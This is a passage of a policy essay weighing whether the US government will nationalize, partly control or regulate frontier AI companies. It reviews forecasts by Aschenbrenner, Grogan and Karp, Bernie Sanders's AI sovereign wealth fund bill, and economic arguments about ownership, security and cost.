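One reason is that officials would probably expect a takeover to damage the American lead. Since the 1980s they have tended to believe that private competition produces faster innovation at lower cost, and a takeover would remove both the competitors and their incentives. The practical obstacles are also large. Microsoft, Google and Meta, whose AI teams are closely tied to the rest of their businesses, were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion. It is hard to see how the government could buy companies of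 that size, and their shareholders would fight it in Congress and the courts. Finally, Cheng argues that the government does not need to own the companies. It wants to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries and to have the best systems for its own use, and it can probably achieve both with narrower measures.

The report groups these measures into thirteen sets of levers, most of which run from mild to severe. It describes them without recommending any.

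1. Oversight could start with access to data about a company's operations and go on to inspections and permanent government liaisons, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations.
2. The government could take part in management by appointing advisers, board members or executives, as it did in 2008 at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.
3. Joint work could grow from single contracts into research partnerships, and ultimately into a federal agency that absorbs the companies' key teams.
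4. Limits on development could oblige companies to report large training runs, then to obtain approval or a licence for them. In an extreme case the government could ban runs above a certain size.
5. Limits on customers could include identity checks, blacklists and government approval of major contracts.
6. Limits on use could require a licence for certain applications and prohibit others, such as autonomous weapons.
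7. Control of compute could mean a register of chips, caps on how much one project may use, or state ownership of the largest data centres.
8. Rules for personnel could require security clearances and restrict foreign travel. At the far end, the government could conscript researchers.
9. Research controls could make some findings secret, restrict their export, or give the government ownership of inventions.
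10. Cybersecurity rules could set minimum protections for model weights, with outside audits and a duty to report breaches.
11. Containment rules could require companies to test models in isolation and to keep a human in charge of certain actions. A federal agency might also hold an off switch.
12. Shareholdings could range from a minority stake or golden share to a majority, as at General Motors in 2009, or a complete purchase.
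13. Special taxes or caps on profit could give the public a share of the companies' gains.

Much of this would have been familiar to the drafters of the 1946 Act. The difference is that Cheng expects the government to use the levers one at a time, in response to events, and to stop once its concerns are addressed.

Three hypothetical scenarios show how the US government might combine the levers. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of researchers with enormous salaries, and the government restricts where those who remain may work and travel. In 2029, the government learns that China has built swarms of autonomous combat drones, so it demands security clearances, puts representatives on company boards and requires permits for advanced chips. In 2035, a biotechnology start-up finds that its AI makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses, and the government buys the company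 and bans similar private research. The government takes full ownership only in this last scenario, where the company is a start-up it can afford.

The obstacles to full ownership are real, but they matter less the more frightened officials are. A Congress that believed China was months away from superintelligence would probably find the money and change the law. Cheng and Aschenbrenner also disagree less than their language suggests, since both expect the government to gain much of its control through contracts and pressure. They differ mainly on whether the leading companies will end up in a single project or remain separate competitors under growing supervision.

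The Cairo Review's mid-2026 assessment, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, divides the same idea into stages. First the government uses tests, reports and disclosures to see what companies are doing. Then it requires its permission for some training runs and releases. After that it brings the companies into its operations, with classified development and priority access to chips and power. Formal nationalization becomes a serious option only if these stages fail or a crisis occurs. The assessment concludes that soft nationalization is already under way and that the real contest is over who has the authority to decide on a release.

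It also names four events that could speed things up:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example in hacking, biology or autonomous research.
- Regulators learn too late about a major training run or jump in capability.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
- China achieves a breakthrough, or pairs its models with military systems in a way that threatens the American advantage.

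### The nuclear path and Karp's warning

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, over whether a developer may restrict lawful military uses of its models, prompted new predictions of state involvement. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. He argues that the state ended up with authority over the national security uses of each, whether it began in a government programme or a private company, and that the same will happen with AI.

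Grogan expects the state to control strategic applications, "not ownership of the underlying physics or mathematics". He predicts that AI will split permanently into a commercial track and a classified one, in which the government trains models on secret intelligence that companies never see. He thinks the government would do best with models whose weights are public, because it could run them on its own machines and no supplier could withdraw them.

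Grogan's historical cases don't all fit his conclusion neatly. He admits that the US government lost its long fight to restrict strong private encryption, yet he counts cryptography as a supporting case because the government had first established the principle that it was entitled to access. If a government's defeat can count as support, it is hard to say what would count against the pattern. He also chose famous cases, and a fair test would include strategically important technologies over which states never claimed special authority.

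Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a company that sells data software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, made a similar forecast for different reasons. He spoke in March 2026 at a Washington summit held by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (a16z, 2026) lists Silicon Valley's obligations to national defence among his themes. *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he told the audience, in crude terms, that an industry that takes away everyone's white-collar jobs and also refuses to serve the military will get its technology nationalized. He feared a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right agree only that the state should take over the industry.

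In Karp's version of the prediction, the state steps in because voters lose their jobs and grow angry at the companies responsible, which they also consider unpatriotic. Officials don't have to believe in superintelligence, or even understand AI very well, for this to happen. This makes his version in some ways more plausible than Aschenbrenner's, because politicians notice unemployment sooner than they notice research trends.

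Karp, however, had a commercial reason to want AI companies to accept the Pentagon's terms, and a warning about nationalization was a good way to press them. Palantir builds other companies' models into its defence software, and Gioino points out that it would have to rebuild part of its platform mid-contract if it lost access to Anthropic's Claude.

Others in the industry took the possibility seriously. Musk called Karp's remark a "good point", according to Futurism. Altman said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory".

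### What would count against the prediction

The US government has not taken over frontier AI, but defenders of the prediction can reasonably reply that officials may doubt the technology is decisive. If so, their inaction is no evidence of what they will do once they are convinced. Someone who had concluded from Fermi's $6,000 in funding that Washington would never build a bomb would have been wrong.

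But if every year of inaction merely shows that officials are not yet convinced, no amount of inaction can count against the prediction. Aschenbrenner's account of Chinese spying has this problem. He expected a strong reaction once the infiltration of American AI developers became clear, and in 2025 *America's Superintelligence Project* claimed that all of them were "almost certainly" penetrated already. The government did not start a state AI project in response, but a defender can always reply that the infiltration is not yet clear enough.

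Testing the prediction requires measuring officials' beliefs about AI separately from whether they take control of it. Officials reveal their beliefs by what they say when saying it could hurt them, by what they spend, and by how far they let the armed forces rely on AI. Trump already regards AI as critical to competition with other states, and takes this as a reason to leave the companies alone. Believing that AI is important is evidently not enough to make a government take control. Officials may also have to believe that private control is dangerous.

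Aschenbrenner's version is the easiest to test because he gave dates. His forecast will have failed if, at the end of 2028, rival companies are still training frontier models on their own authority and there is no joint project under government direction. His deeper claim, that a revolutionary technology draws in the state, would also be seriously weakened if AI were by then doing most AI research and the president and congressional leaders openly called it decisive for national security. If AI had stalled, Kannegieter's doubts would look justified and the claim about states would remain untested.

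Soft nationalization is much harder to refute, since the thirteen sets of levers cover nearly everything a government might do to a company. A fair test would count only powers that a company cannot decline. The prediction would fail if, at the end of 2028, models were far more dangerous than in August 2024 but the federal government had no more binding power over their training, security or release. Early evidence on this measure counts against the prediction, because Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules five months after the report came out. The prediction could also fail if the government seized or bought a leading developer without trying lesser measures first. The Cairo Review's four triggers allow a quicker check. If one of them plainly occurs and a year passes without any new binding authority, that would be evidence against the staged version.

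Grogan sets no deadline, and he says his analysis does not depend on whether Anthropic wins its lawsuit against the government. The end of 2028 seems a fair deadline for him too. If the armed forces still rely then on a model whose private developer can forbid lawful uses or withdraw the service at will, and the developer has suffered no lasting penalty, the state has not gained the authority he considers inevitable.

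Karp's warning applies only if companies both destroy many white-collar jobs and refuse the military. If both happen on a large scale, and neither chamber of the Congress elected in November 2026 votes on public ownership before its term ends in January 2029, he will have overestimated the anger or its effect. If the companies give the Pentagon what it wants, his prediction will never be tested.

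## The case for public ownership or direction of advanced AI

Some people want the state to take over AI, and not all of them are on the left. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government had blacklisted its rival Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, spent part of that weekend answering questions on X to defend the decision. That weekend Altman also said that AGI might be better as a government project, though he did not expect this to happen.

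Altman's remark was an aside rather than a proposal. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes the journalist Casey Newton, who thought Altman did not want the government to nationalize AI companies, "at least not right now". Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Altman also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". The two views are consistent, since planning a public project is very different from punishing a supplier for refusing the government's terms.

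Others have argued for state control at more length, citing the harm AI could do, the risk of espionage, voters' right to decide, and the public's claim to a share of the money. These arguments support quite different amounts of control.

### Harm to people outside the company

A company that builds a dangerous model keeps most of the profit if things go well but bears only a small part of the harm if they go badly. The rest falls on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call this an externality, and it can badly distort the company's choices.

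Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has just trained a new model. If it launches now instead of testing for another six months, it will beat a rival and earn an extra $50 billion. Skipping the tests also adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would do $20 trillion of damage. The company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Its expected net gain from launching now is $40 billion, so it launches. The expected damage to the world is 1 percent of $20 trillion, or $200 billion, which is four times the company's extra earnings.

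The company would launch at any added risk below 5 percent, because 5 percent of $1 trillion is $50 billion. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would launch only at an added risk below 0.25 percent. Its threshold is therefore twenty times too high, a factor equal to the total damage divided by what the company has to lose. The same problem arises whenever a catastrophe would cost more than the company is worth.

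Competition strengthens the incentive to launch. If a rival is going to launch an untested model anyway, waiting costs the company $50 billion and barely reduces the danger, so even a company whose leaders put the public's safety first might launch.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that something like this has already happened. The founders of both companies feared what Google and Meta would do with AI and claimed that they could be trusted to do better, but Schneier and Sanders think the same market incentives then captured them too. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and still works there, which the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman calls "capitalist nihilism". That may be right,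 but people in Hubinger's position often believe that someone less careful would otherwise do the work, which is the problem of the rival again.

This argument does not by itself require public ownership. Lawsuits would not be enough, because no court can collect $20 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. But a regulator with the power to delay any launch, which is roughly what Amodei is asking for, would solve the problem in the example and could stop both companies at once.

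People who favour ownership reply that a regulator knows only what the company shows it. Ackerman complains that almost nobody outside the companies can tell whether they are building something that could kill everyone or committing fraud. But a board director sees plans before a training run begins. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, therefore wants the government to have as many board seats as the other shareholders, so it can block harmful decisions.

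Board seats would help only if the directors were free to put safety above profit, since a public fund seeking the highest share price would also launch the untested model. Sanders's bill allows them to put safety first, but it bars the public's representatives from coordinating how rival companies compete, so they probably could not make both companies wait. A resident inspector with the power to halt a training run would provide most of the same protection without the government owning any shares.

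A government would also weigh the risk imperfectly. If a quarter of the damage fell on Americans, a US government that cared only about them would accept an added risk of up to 1 percent. That is much better than the company's 5 percent but still four times too high.

### Protecting the weights from other states

Aschenbrenner's argument from espionage depends on how well companies can protect their model weights, which RAND grades on a scale from SL1 to SL5. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached SL3, which means none could reliably keep out criminal gangs or stop its own staff from stealing a model. He thought companies might need help from their country's intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5, which concern attacks by states. Companies have presumably improved since 2024, but in November 2026 Anthropic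 still gave the security of its weights as a main reason for delaying its next training run.

If China's best spies are the threat, the state has to be involved in some way. A company can buy better locks and hire better engineers, but it cannot legally intercept a foreign agency's messages or check job applicants against classified files, and it cannot threaten to retaliate against another country.

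But the state does not have to own the company. American defence contractors keep military secrets in private buildings, under government rules and with government-vetted staff. Belfield himself proposes improving security through regulation. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their weights, and the rules would then get stricter as models become more dangerous. The US government could require SL5 as a condition of training and help companies meet it.

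Supporters of a public project have a better reply, which is that security is expensive and slows research, so a company that takes it seriously may lose to one that does not, though strict rules would deal with this if they applied to everyone. Another better reply is that one heavily guarded facility is easier to protect than five companies that all sell their models around the world. For this reason, Belfield suggests concentrating frontier training at secure sites.

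This second reply has some force, although foreign spies also know where to look when there is only a single site. State control does not guarantee security. The army ran the Manhattan Project under wartime secrecy, and Alan Nunn May still gave information about it to the Soviet Union.

### Who has the right to decide

Ackerman's own argument is mainly about democracy. In his October 2026 column he attacks a bill Anthropic drafted that would let regulators block the release of any model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller disasters acceptable. But he is right that it is odd for a company to propose the number of deaths at which the government may interfere with its product.

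Three days later, Ackerman (2026) published *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, a reply to readers who had mistaken the column for a call to bail the companies out. He calls nationalization a "sovereignty question" and says the owners should get nothing. He had learned from a reader how much France paid to industry when it nationalized companies in the 1980s.

Ackerman had made a fuller case a year earlier in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars. AI industry leaders say the technology is vital to national security, and Altman has compared it to the atomic bomb. Ackerman argues that if they are right, a few billionaires should not control it. He adds that only the state has comparable power, and that the industry is trying to make the state depend on AI.

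Strict regulation would seem to address the concern that private control of advanced AI is undemocratic. Congress decides which tests a drug must pass, and few people think that private ownership of drug companies makes those decisions undemocratic. Likewise, if elected representatives set binding limits on the training and release of AI, they make the important decisions.

Ackerman would probably say that they will never get the chance. He describes different parts of the AI industry competing to outspend one another in the 2026 midterm elections, and thinks they will go on "buying legislators". On this view, the companies are too rich to regulate, and only losing their property would end their influence.

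This argument also counts against public ownership, because an industry that can stop Congress from passing a licensing law can surely stop it from confiscating shares. Ackerman would therefore rely on the president. He expects an AI crash, after which companies will ask for public money, and he wants a president to use the Defense Production Act to take control of them on nearly confiscatory terms. He admits that outright nationalization under the Act may be impossible. If the Supreme Court blocked the plan, he would consider adding justices.

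That plan fits badly with an argument based on democracy. Even an elected president would escape most of the checks that make elected government trustworthy by seizing an industry by order and then enlarging the court to uphold the seizure. The case for leaving these decisions to elected bodies is much stronger when it means leaving them to Congress. It then supports passing a law, either to regulate the companies or to buy them.

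Italy's Five Star Movement made a related argument in September 2026, when it called for "state-run artificial intelligence" to protect public institutions from the influence of big technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the party has confused state control with technological sovereignty, which means a country's authority over its own data and systems. Private Italian or European companies could in principle provide that. If a country depends on American models, its parliament cannot regulate a company in San Francisco very effectively, so a domestic supplier would help whether or not the state owned it.

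### A share of the money

Sanders makes an economic case for public ownership in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article from June 2026. He says that companies trained AI on books, songs, journalism, code and conversations that millions of people had produced, mostly without asking or paying them. He concludes that AI is a public resource and that the public should share in the wealth it creates, as Norwegians and Alaskans do with oil.

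He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate on 18 June. These are its main terms:

- The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.
- Each company would pay in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would be left with 5 percent.
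- The Treasury would get the same mix of share classes as the existing owners, so founders could not keep control by handing over shares with few votes.
- Companies would owe further shares whenever they issued stock to new investors or staff. Sanders calls the tax "one-time", but this rule would keep the public's half from shrinking.
- A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.
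- A commission of seven would vote the shares. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party.
- Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. It could not use the fund to rescue a failing AI company.

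*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund would pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Paying out 5 percent of $7 trillion would provide the necessary $350 billion, but the source of the cash is less clear. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make its payments. If the fund kept all its shares, it would depend on dividends, and several of the best-known AI companies lose money. The fund would probably own half of Nvidia's AI business, which is very profitable, but even that might not provide enough cash.

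The press release also claims, wrongly, that the companies and not the government would bear the losses if share prices fell. The public would own half the shares, so it would bear half the losses. It would be fairer to say that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

The bill has little chance of passing. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the bill was introduced and sent to the Senate Finance Committee on the same day. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, although the general idea of sharing AI profits had supporters in both parties and in the industry. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

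Critics deny that the public already has a claim to these companies. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) argues that everyone builds on earlier work, but that "influence does not create ownership" and does not entitle the government to half of what they make. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, rejects the comparison with oil. He points out that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from resources that their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

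The argument from training data faces good objections. If companies took people's work unlawfully, they owe the authors money, and it isn't obvious why the Treasury should collect it. Many of those authors also aren't American. Sanders says AI must benefit humanity, but his fund would pay people in the United States.

A better argument for sharing the money is based on possible job losses rather than on who wrote the training data. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) says technology executives can hardly complain if the public takes part of their companies, since they themselves predict terrible effects on people's livelihoods. If AI does replace much of the workforce, income will shift from workers to shareholders. People who lose their wages will need another source of income, and giving them shares is one way to provide it.

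An ordinary tax on profits is another option, and it would leave the companies in private hands. Sanders prefers stock because he thinks it is far more valuable. A profits tax would collect little from a company that spends everything it earns on new data centres, while its shares may already be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the government could collect just as much by taking shares without votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed public wealth funds of some kind, and Altman has suggested a 5 percent stake. Sanders wants voting shares because he also wants control, and to justify control he needs the arguments about harm and democracy.

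Ownership could even make control harder. DeHaven warns that a government that owns part of an AI company cannot regulate, tax and investigate that company neutrally. The yearly payments would add to the problem. If a safety rule cut the fund's value by a tenth, it would cost every American about $100 a year, and people would complain to their members of Congress.

The proposal also divides people who share Sanders's aims. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) agrees with him that the concentration of power among technology billionaires is the most urgent danger from AI, but reaches a "vastly different conclusion" about the remedy. Some socialists dislike the plan more. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls AI a weapon against workers, designed to make their labour cheaper, and says that changing its owner would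 not alter this. That objection underrates the owner's choices, since a public owner could refuse to sell some products, but it is a fair criticism of a fund whose payments would grow as AI replaced more workers.

The public would also risk buying into a bubble. The Trump administration was considering stakes of its own in June 2026, and Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". Sanders's version avoids the worst of this risk because the government would put in no money.

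### Designs for a public project

Under Sanders's bill, OpenAI, Anthropic and the other AI companies would remain separate and keep competing. Other proposals would have the government direct AI development.

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In November 2024 it urged Congress to set up and fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. It recommended multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the Defense Department give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of nearly all others.

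Despite its name, the commission's proposal involved much less state control than the Manhattan Project. Groves's contractors ran government-owned plants, whereas the companies in the commission's plan would have kept their own property and shareholders. The government would have been a very large customer with the right to have its orders filled first.

The commission's main concern was competition with China, but that competition gives a government some of the same bad incentives as a company. A state that expects to gain enormously from being first will also be tempted to skip six months of tests. A national project could stop American companies from racing one another and still race against China.

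To avoid this, Belfield, who works at the University of Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would carry out frontier training runs as a joint project, at sites with extensive security. He argues that it would be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a project run by one state or by big technology companies. It could also spread the cost. He projected in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Its data centre would contain tens of millions of chips and use as much electricity as a city of a million people, and the whole effort would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

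He would build the partnership in five steps:

1. The governments and companies agree on a pilot project.
2. They run it.
3. They gradually increase their investment, using what they learned from the pilot.
4. They bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership.
5. They seek agreements with adversaries.

Countries would have a strong reason to join, because membership would give them access to advanced chips they could not easily get elsewhere. Their governments would also represent more of the potential victims when decisions were made. If half of the $20 trillion of damage in the earlier example fell on member countries, a partnership that cared only about their citizens would accept an added risk of up to 0.5 percent, compared with 1 percent for a US government acting alone. However, spies would have more governments and more staff to recruit from.

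Belfield wants regulation alongside the partnership, with domestic rules for large training runs, an international agency to check that countries enforce them, and an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries that don't. All three could exist without a public project, and they would deal with much of the harm and some of the espionage. The case for the partnership therefore depends on what it would add, mainly common security and an end to the race among its members. Researchers disagree about whether a single project would be safer in practice.

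All of this depends on his assumption that better AI will keep requiring more compute. If developers find much more efficient algorithms, or learn to train frontier models across many small sites, he accepts that there would be far less reason to build these institutions. A partnership that owned the world's largest data centre would then have no special control over the technology.

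## The case for private development under regulation

Most opponents of public ownership accept that advanced AI needs some rules. But they doubt that the government could develop it as well as the companies do, and they don't trust the government with the power that ownership would bring. Many also object to the price, which became much easier to estimate in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public.

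### Whether the government could do the work

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued against nationalization in a column for The Free Press in March 2026. According to a summary, TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), his case is about what governments can do, not ideology. The army built the atomic bomb from the top down, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state controls far more of the economy. Governments have a poor record with advanced software, and they cannot easily match the tens of millions of dollars that top researchers earn. Cowen expects that switching to bureaucratic procurement would destroy the companies behind the progress and give other countries the lead.

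Companies have built the best models so far, but this is limited evidence about whether governments could, because no government has yet tried to build its own frontier model on the scale of the leading companies. In 1942 the US Army had never separated uranium on an industrial scale, so it hired contractors. A government that wanted a frontier model could likewise hire people who know how to train one.

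The comparison has limits because the army wanted one product and could test it by detonating it, while AI developers sell to millions of people and learn from them what their models get wrong. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October, largely because programmers wanted its coding tool. A secret military project would have no such customers to provide feedback or revenue. A state-owned company that kept selling to the public would still have both, so this objection applies more to secrecy than to state ownership.

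NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, frames the argument around rivalry with China and warns that "we cannot out-nationalize a totalitarian state". The group has an obvious interest in the matter. Its argument is also hard to reconcile with Cowen's, because if private companies build China's best models too, the United States has no nationalized rival to copy.

Cowen's second worry is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". *The AI arms race* (2026), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the end of the column, where he calls this the biggest risk. He gives the Vietnam War as an example of how the United States can do harm. He still wants the armed forces to use AI, through "a prudent technocratic approach to military procurement", which would make the government a careful customer of private companies.

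### Politics and favouritism

Adam Thierer, writing for R Street, a free-market research group in Washington, expects a government that owned AI companies to run them for political ends. He argues that in a competitive market nobody has to decide in advance which technical methods will succeed, because companies try different ones and customers choose. Some of today's leading developers were unknown to the public a few years ago. A government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which companies and methods to support, and the companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials.

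His best example is U.S. Steel, in which the Trump administration holds a special stake. The administration used that stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. This may have been good for the plant's workers, but it shows how an official with a veto can use it for purposes that have little to do with why the government wanted the stake. A government with a similar veto at an AI company could use it to protect a data centre in a swing state.

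Supporters of public ownership can answer that the American technology industry owes much to the state. The internet began as a Defense Department research network, and companies took it over once it worked. Thierer credits its success to companies' freedom to experiment, which is fair for the period after they took over. This history supports public funding at the early research stage and private development at the product stage, but people disagree about which stage frontier AI now resembles.

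For his other main example, on regulation, Thierer quotes Alfred Kahn, an economist who observed in 1971 that officials responsible for an industry's performance tend to confuse the public interest with the interests of its existing companies. President Jimmy Carter later brought Kahn in to reform the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that the government should abolish it, and Congress did.

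The airlines that Kahn worried about were private companies under strict regulation, which is what many opponents of nationalization want for AI. Thierer is consistent in opposing both nationalization and strict regulation. He prefers taxes and rules that apply to every industry, and he counts licensing and extensive reviews among the harms that nationalization would bring. The regulator that Amodei wants would need licensing and extensive reviews. Amodei and Thierer agree that companies should stay private, but Amodei's position on regulation is arguably closer to Bernie Sanders's than to Thierer's.

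Thierer also worries about speech, as does David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, quotes a post that Sacks published on X in June. Sacks told conservatives who fear a digital currency run by the central bank that they should fear a central government AI even more. He wrote that such a system "won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality". He imagined officials using it to rewrite history, watch Americans on a mass scale, and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He partly blamed the popularity of Sanders's bill on Altman and Amodei's predictions of enormous job losses, and said he could "almost support" the bill as a tax on their stupidity.

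A government doesn't need to own shares in a company to exert the kind of control that Sacks describes, and owning them doesn't guarantee it. Thierer himself complains that Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke private broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. A president who wanted to influence what AI tells people could threaten a private developer's contracts or permits in the same way. Britain's BBC is publicly owned, but ministers regularly object to its coverage.

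Private ownership still gives some protection, since a president would have to pressure several competing companies instead of giving one instruction. How much this protection matters depends on how dangerous concentrated power would be in a state project and in the companies.

### What economists say about ownership

Thierer and Sacks assume that the government would abuse its position. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) assumes instead that the government is honest and wants only the public good, and asks when it should still leave a service to a private company. The paper's main example is prisons.

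If a contract could specify everything the government wanted, they argue, ownership wouldn't matter, because the government could give a contractor the same instructions as its own employees and get the same result. In practice every contract leaves some things out, and whoever owns the facility decides them.

In their model, one manager runs a facility and can put effort into two things that the contract does not cover. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs. It saves an amount *c(e)* but reduces quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* goes into improving quality, which is worth *β(i)* after the cost of the improvement. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. The best result for society is the one that maximises:

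*c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, so she keeps the whole saving and ignores the damage to quality. To profit from an improvement, she has to persuade the government to pay more for it, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. She therefore maximises:

*c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*

A government employee needs permission for any change. The government could also replace him and keep some of his ideas, so he can bargain only over the fraction of the gain that depends on him. Hart and colleagues call this fraction λ. He gets half of it, and maximises:

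*(λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*

Suppose that λ is one half, so the employee gets a quarter of any net gain. A cut would take $1 million of effort, save $10 million and do $9.5 million of damage. Counting the effort, society would be $500,000 worse off. The private owner would make $9 million from the cut, so she would go ahead with it. The employee would get only a quarter of $500,000 for $1 million of effort, so he would not.

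Suppose a private owner and a public employee could each make an improvement worth $10 million with $3 million of effort. The owner would get half the value, $5 million, and so would make the improvement. The employee would get $2.5 million and so would not, although society would have gained $7 million. In this model, costs are always lower under private ownership than under public ownership, but quality can be better or worse.

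Hart and colleagues conclude that private companies should usually make weapons, because innovation is extremely important and the government can write a contract that says how a weapon must perform and then test it. But they think the state should keep control of nuclear weapons once they exist. A company that owned them could refuse to release them in an emergency until the government paid an enormous sum. The government can also dismiss one of its own generals as soon as it suspects treason, whereas it would have to wait for a company to clearly breach its contract, and by then it might be too late.

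AI resembles both cases. Innovation matters as much in AI as in weapons, and customers can usually tell whether a model writes working programs. Hart and colleagues show that private owners have the right incentives when customers can judge quality and many suppliers compete. This is a good argument for leaving most AI products to the market, even though only a few companies compete at the frontier.

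Safety is closer to their example of prisons. A company can shorten its tests or spend less on protecting its weights without its customers noticing, and much of the resulting harm would fall on other people. The problem could be worse than in the model, which assumes that a cut never does more damage than it saves. Skipping six months of tests, as in the earlier example, would break that assumption.

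Whether regulation can solve this depends on how much of safety rules can specify. Hart and colleagues point out that any regulation can be seen as an incomplete contract. A requirement to protect model weights against particular kinds of attack is fairly easy to write and test, but a requirement that a model never deceive its users is much harder, because nobody can list every situation in advance. Private ownership under regulation looks best where rules that are easy to write and test can address the important risks.

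Regulation also has to be enforced, and one of the prison cases is discouraging. ESMOR ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the federal immigration service, having won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. It broke the contract's terms on training and told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials who worked on site. When the detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service could have enforced the contract more firmly but did not. The case suggests that placing resident inspectors at AI companies may not be enough to ensure that the rules are enforced.

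The wider evidence on prisons is limited. A Tennessee study counted 214 injuries over fifteen months at a private prison, compared with 21 and 51 at two public ones. But the state suspected that the prisons reported injuries differently, and it rated all three highly.

Hart and colleagues also consider dishonest governments. Corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a company will pay them more for a valuable contract than an official will pay for a job. Politicians who want to reward their supporters with jobs keep too much in public hands. Americans who worry about AI companies' political donations are describing something like the first problem, and Thierer's steelworks is an example of the second.

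The theory therefore favours private development for ordinary AI products, and public control or very precise rules for the most dangerous uses. Applying both conclusions at once is hard because the same model may help a student with an essay and someone else with an attack on a power grid.

### The price of taking over

Ord's estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost is roughly $40 billion in today's money. Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests* cites a Congressional Research Service report that put the average at $4.4 billion a year in 2008 dollars, or about $7 billion now. Both figures understate how large the project was for its time, because the American economy was much smaller then. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* instead uses the project's share of national output, which was 0.4 percent in the peak year. The same share today would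 be about $122 billion.

Technology companies now spend far more than that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four largest spenders' investment plans for 2026, as they stood at the end of October. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. The total of $720 to $740 billion is around 2.4 percent of American output, six times the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year. At this rate, the four companies spend the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's entire cost about every 20 days.

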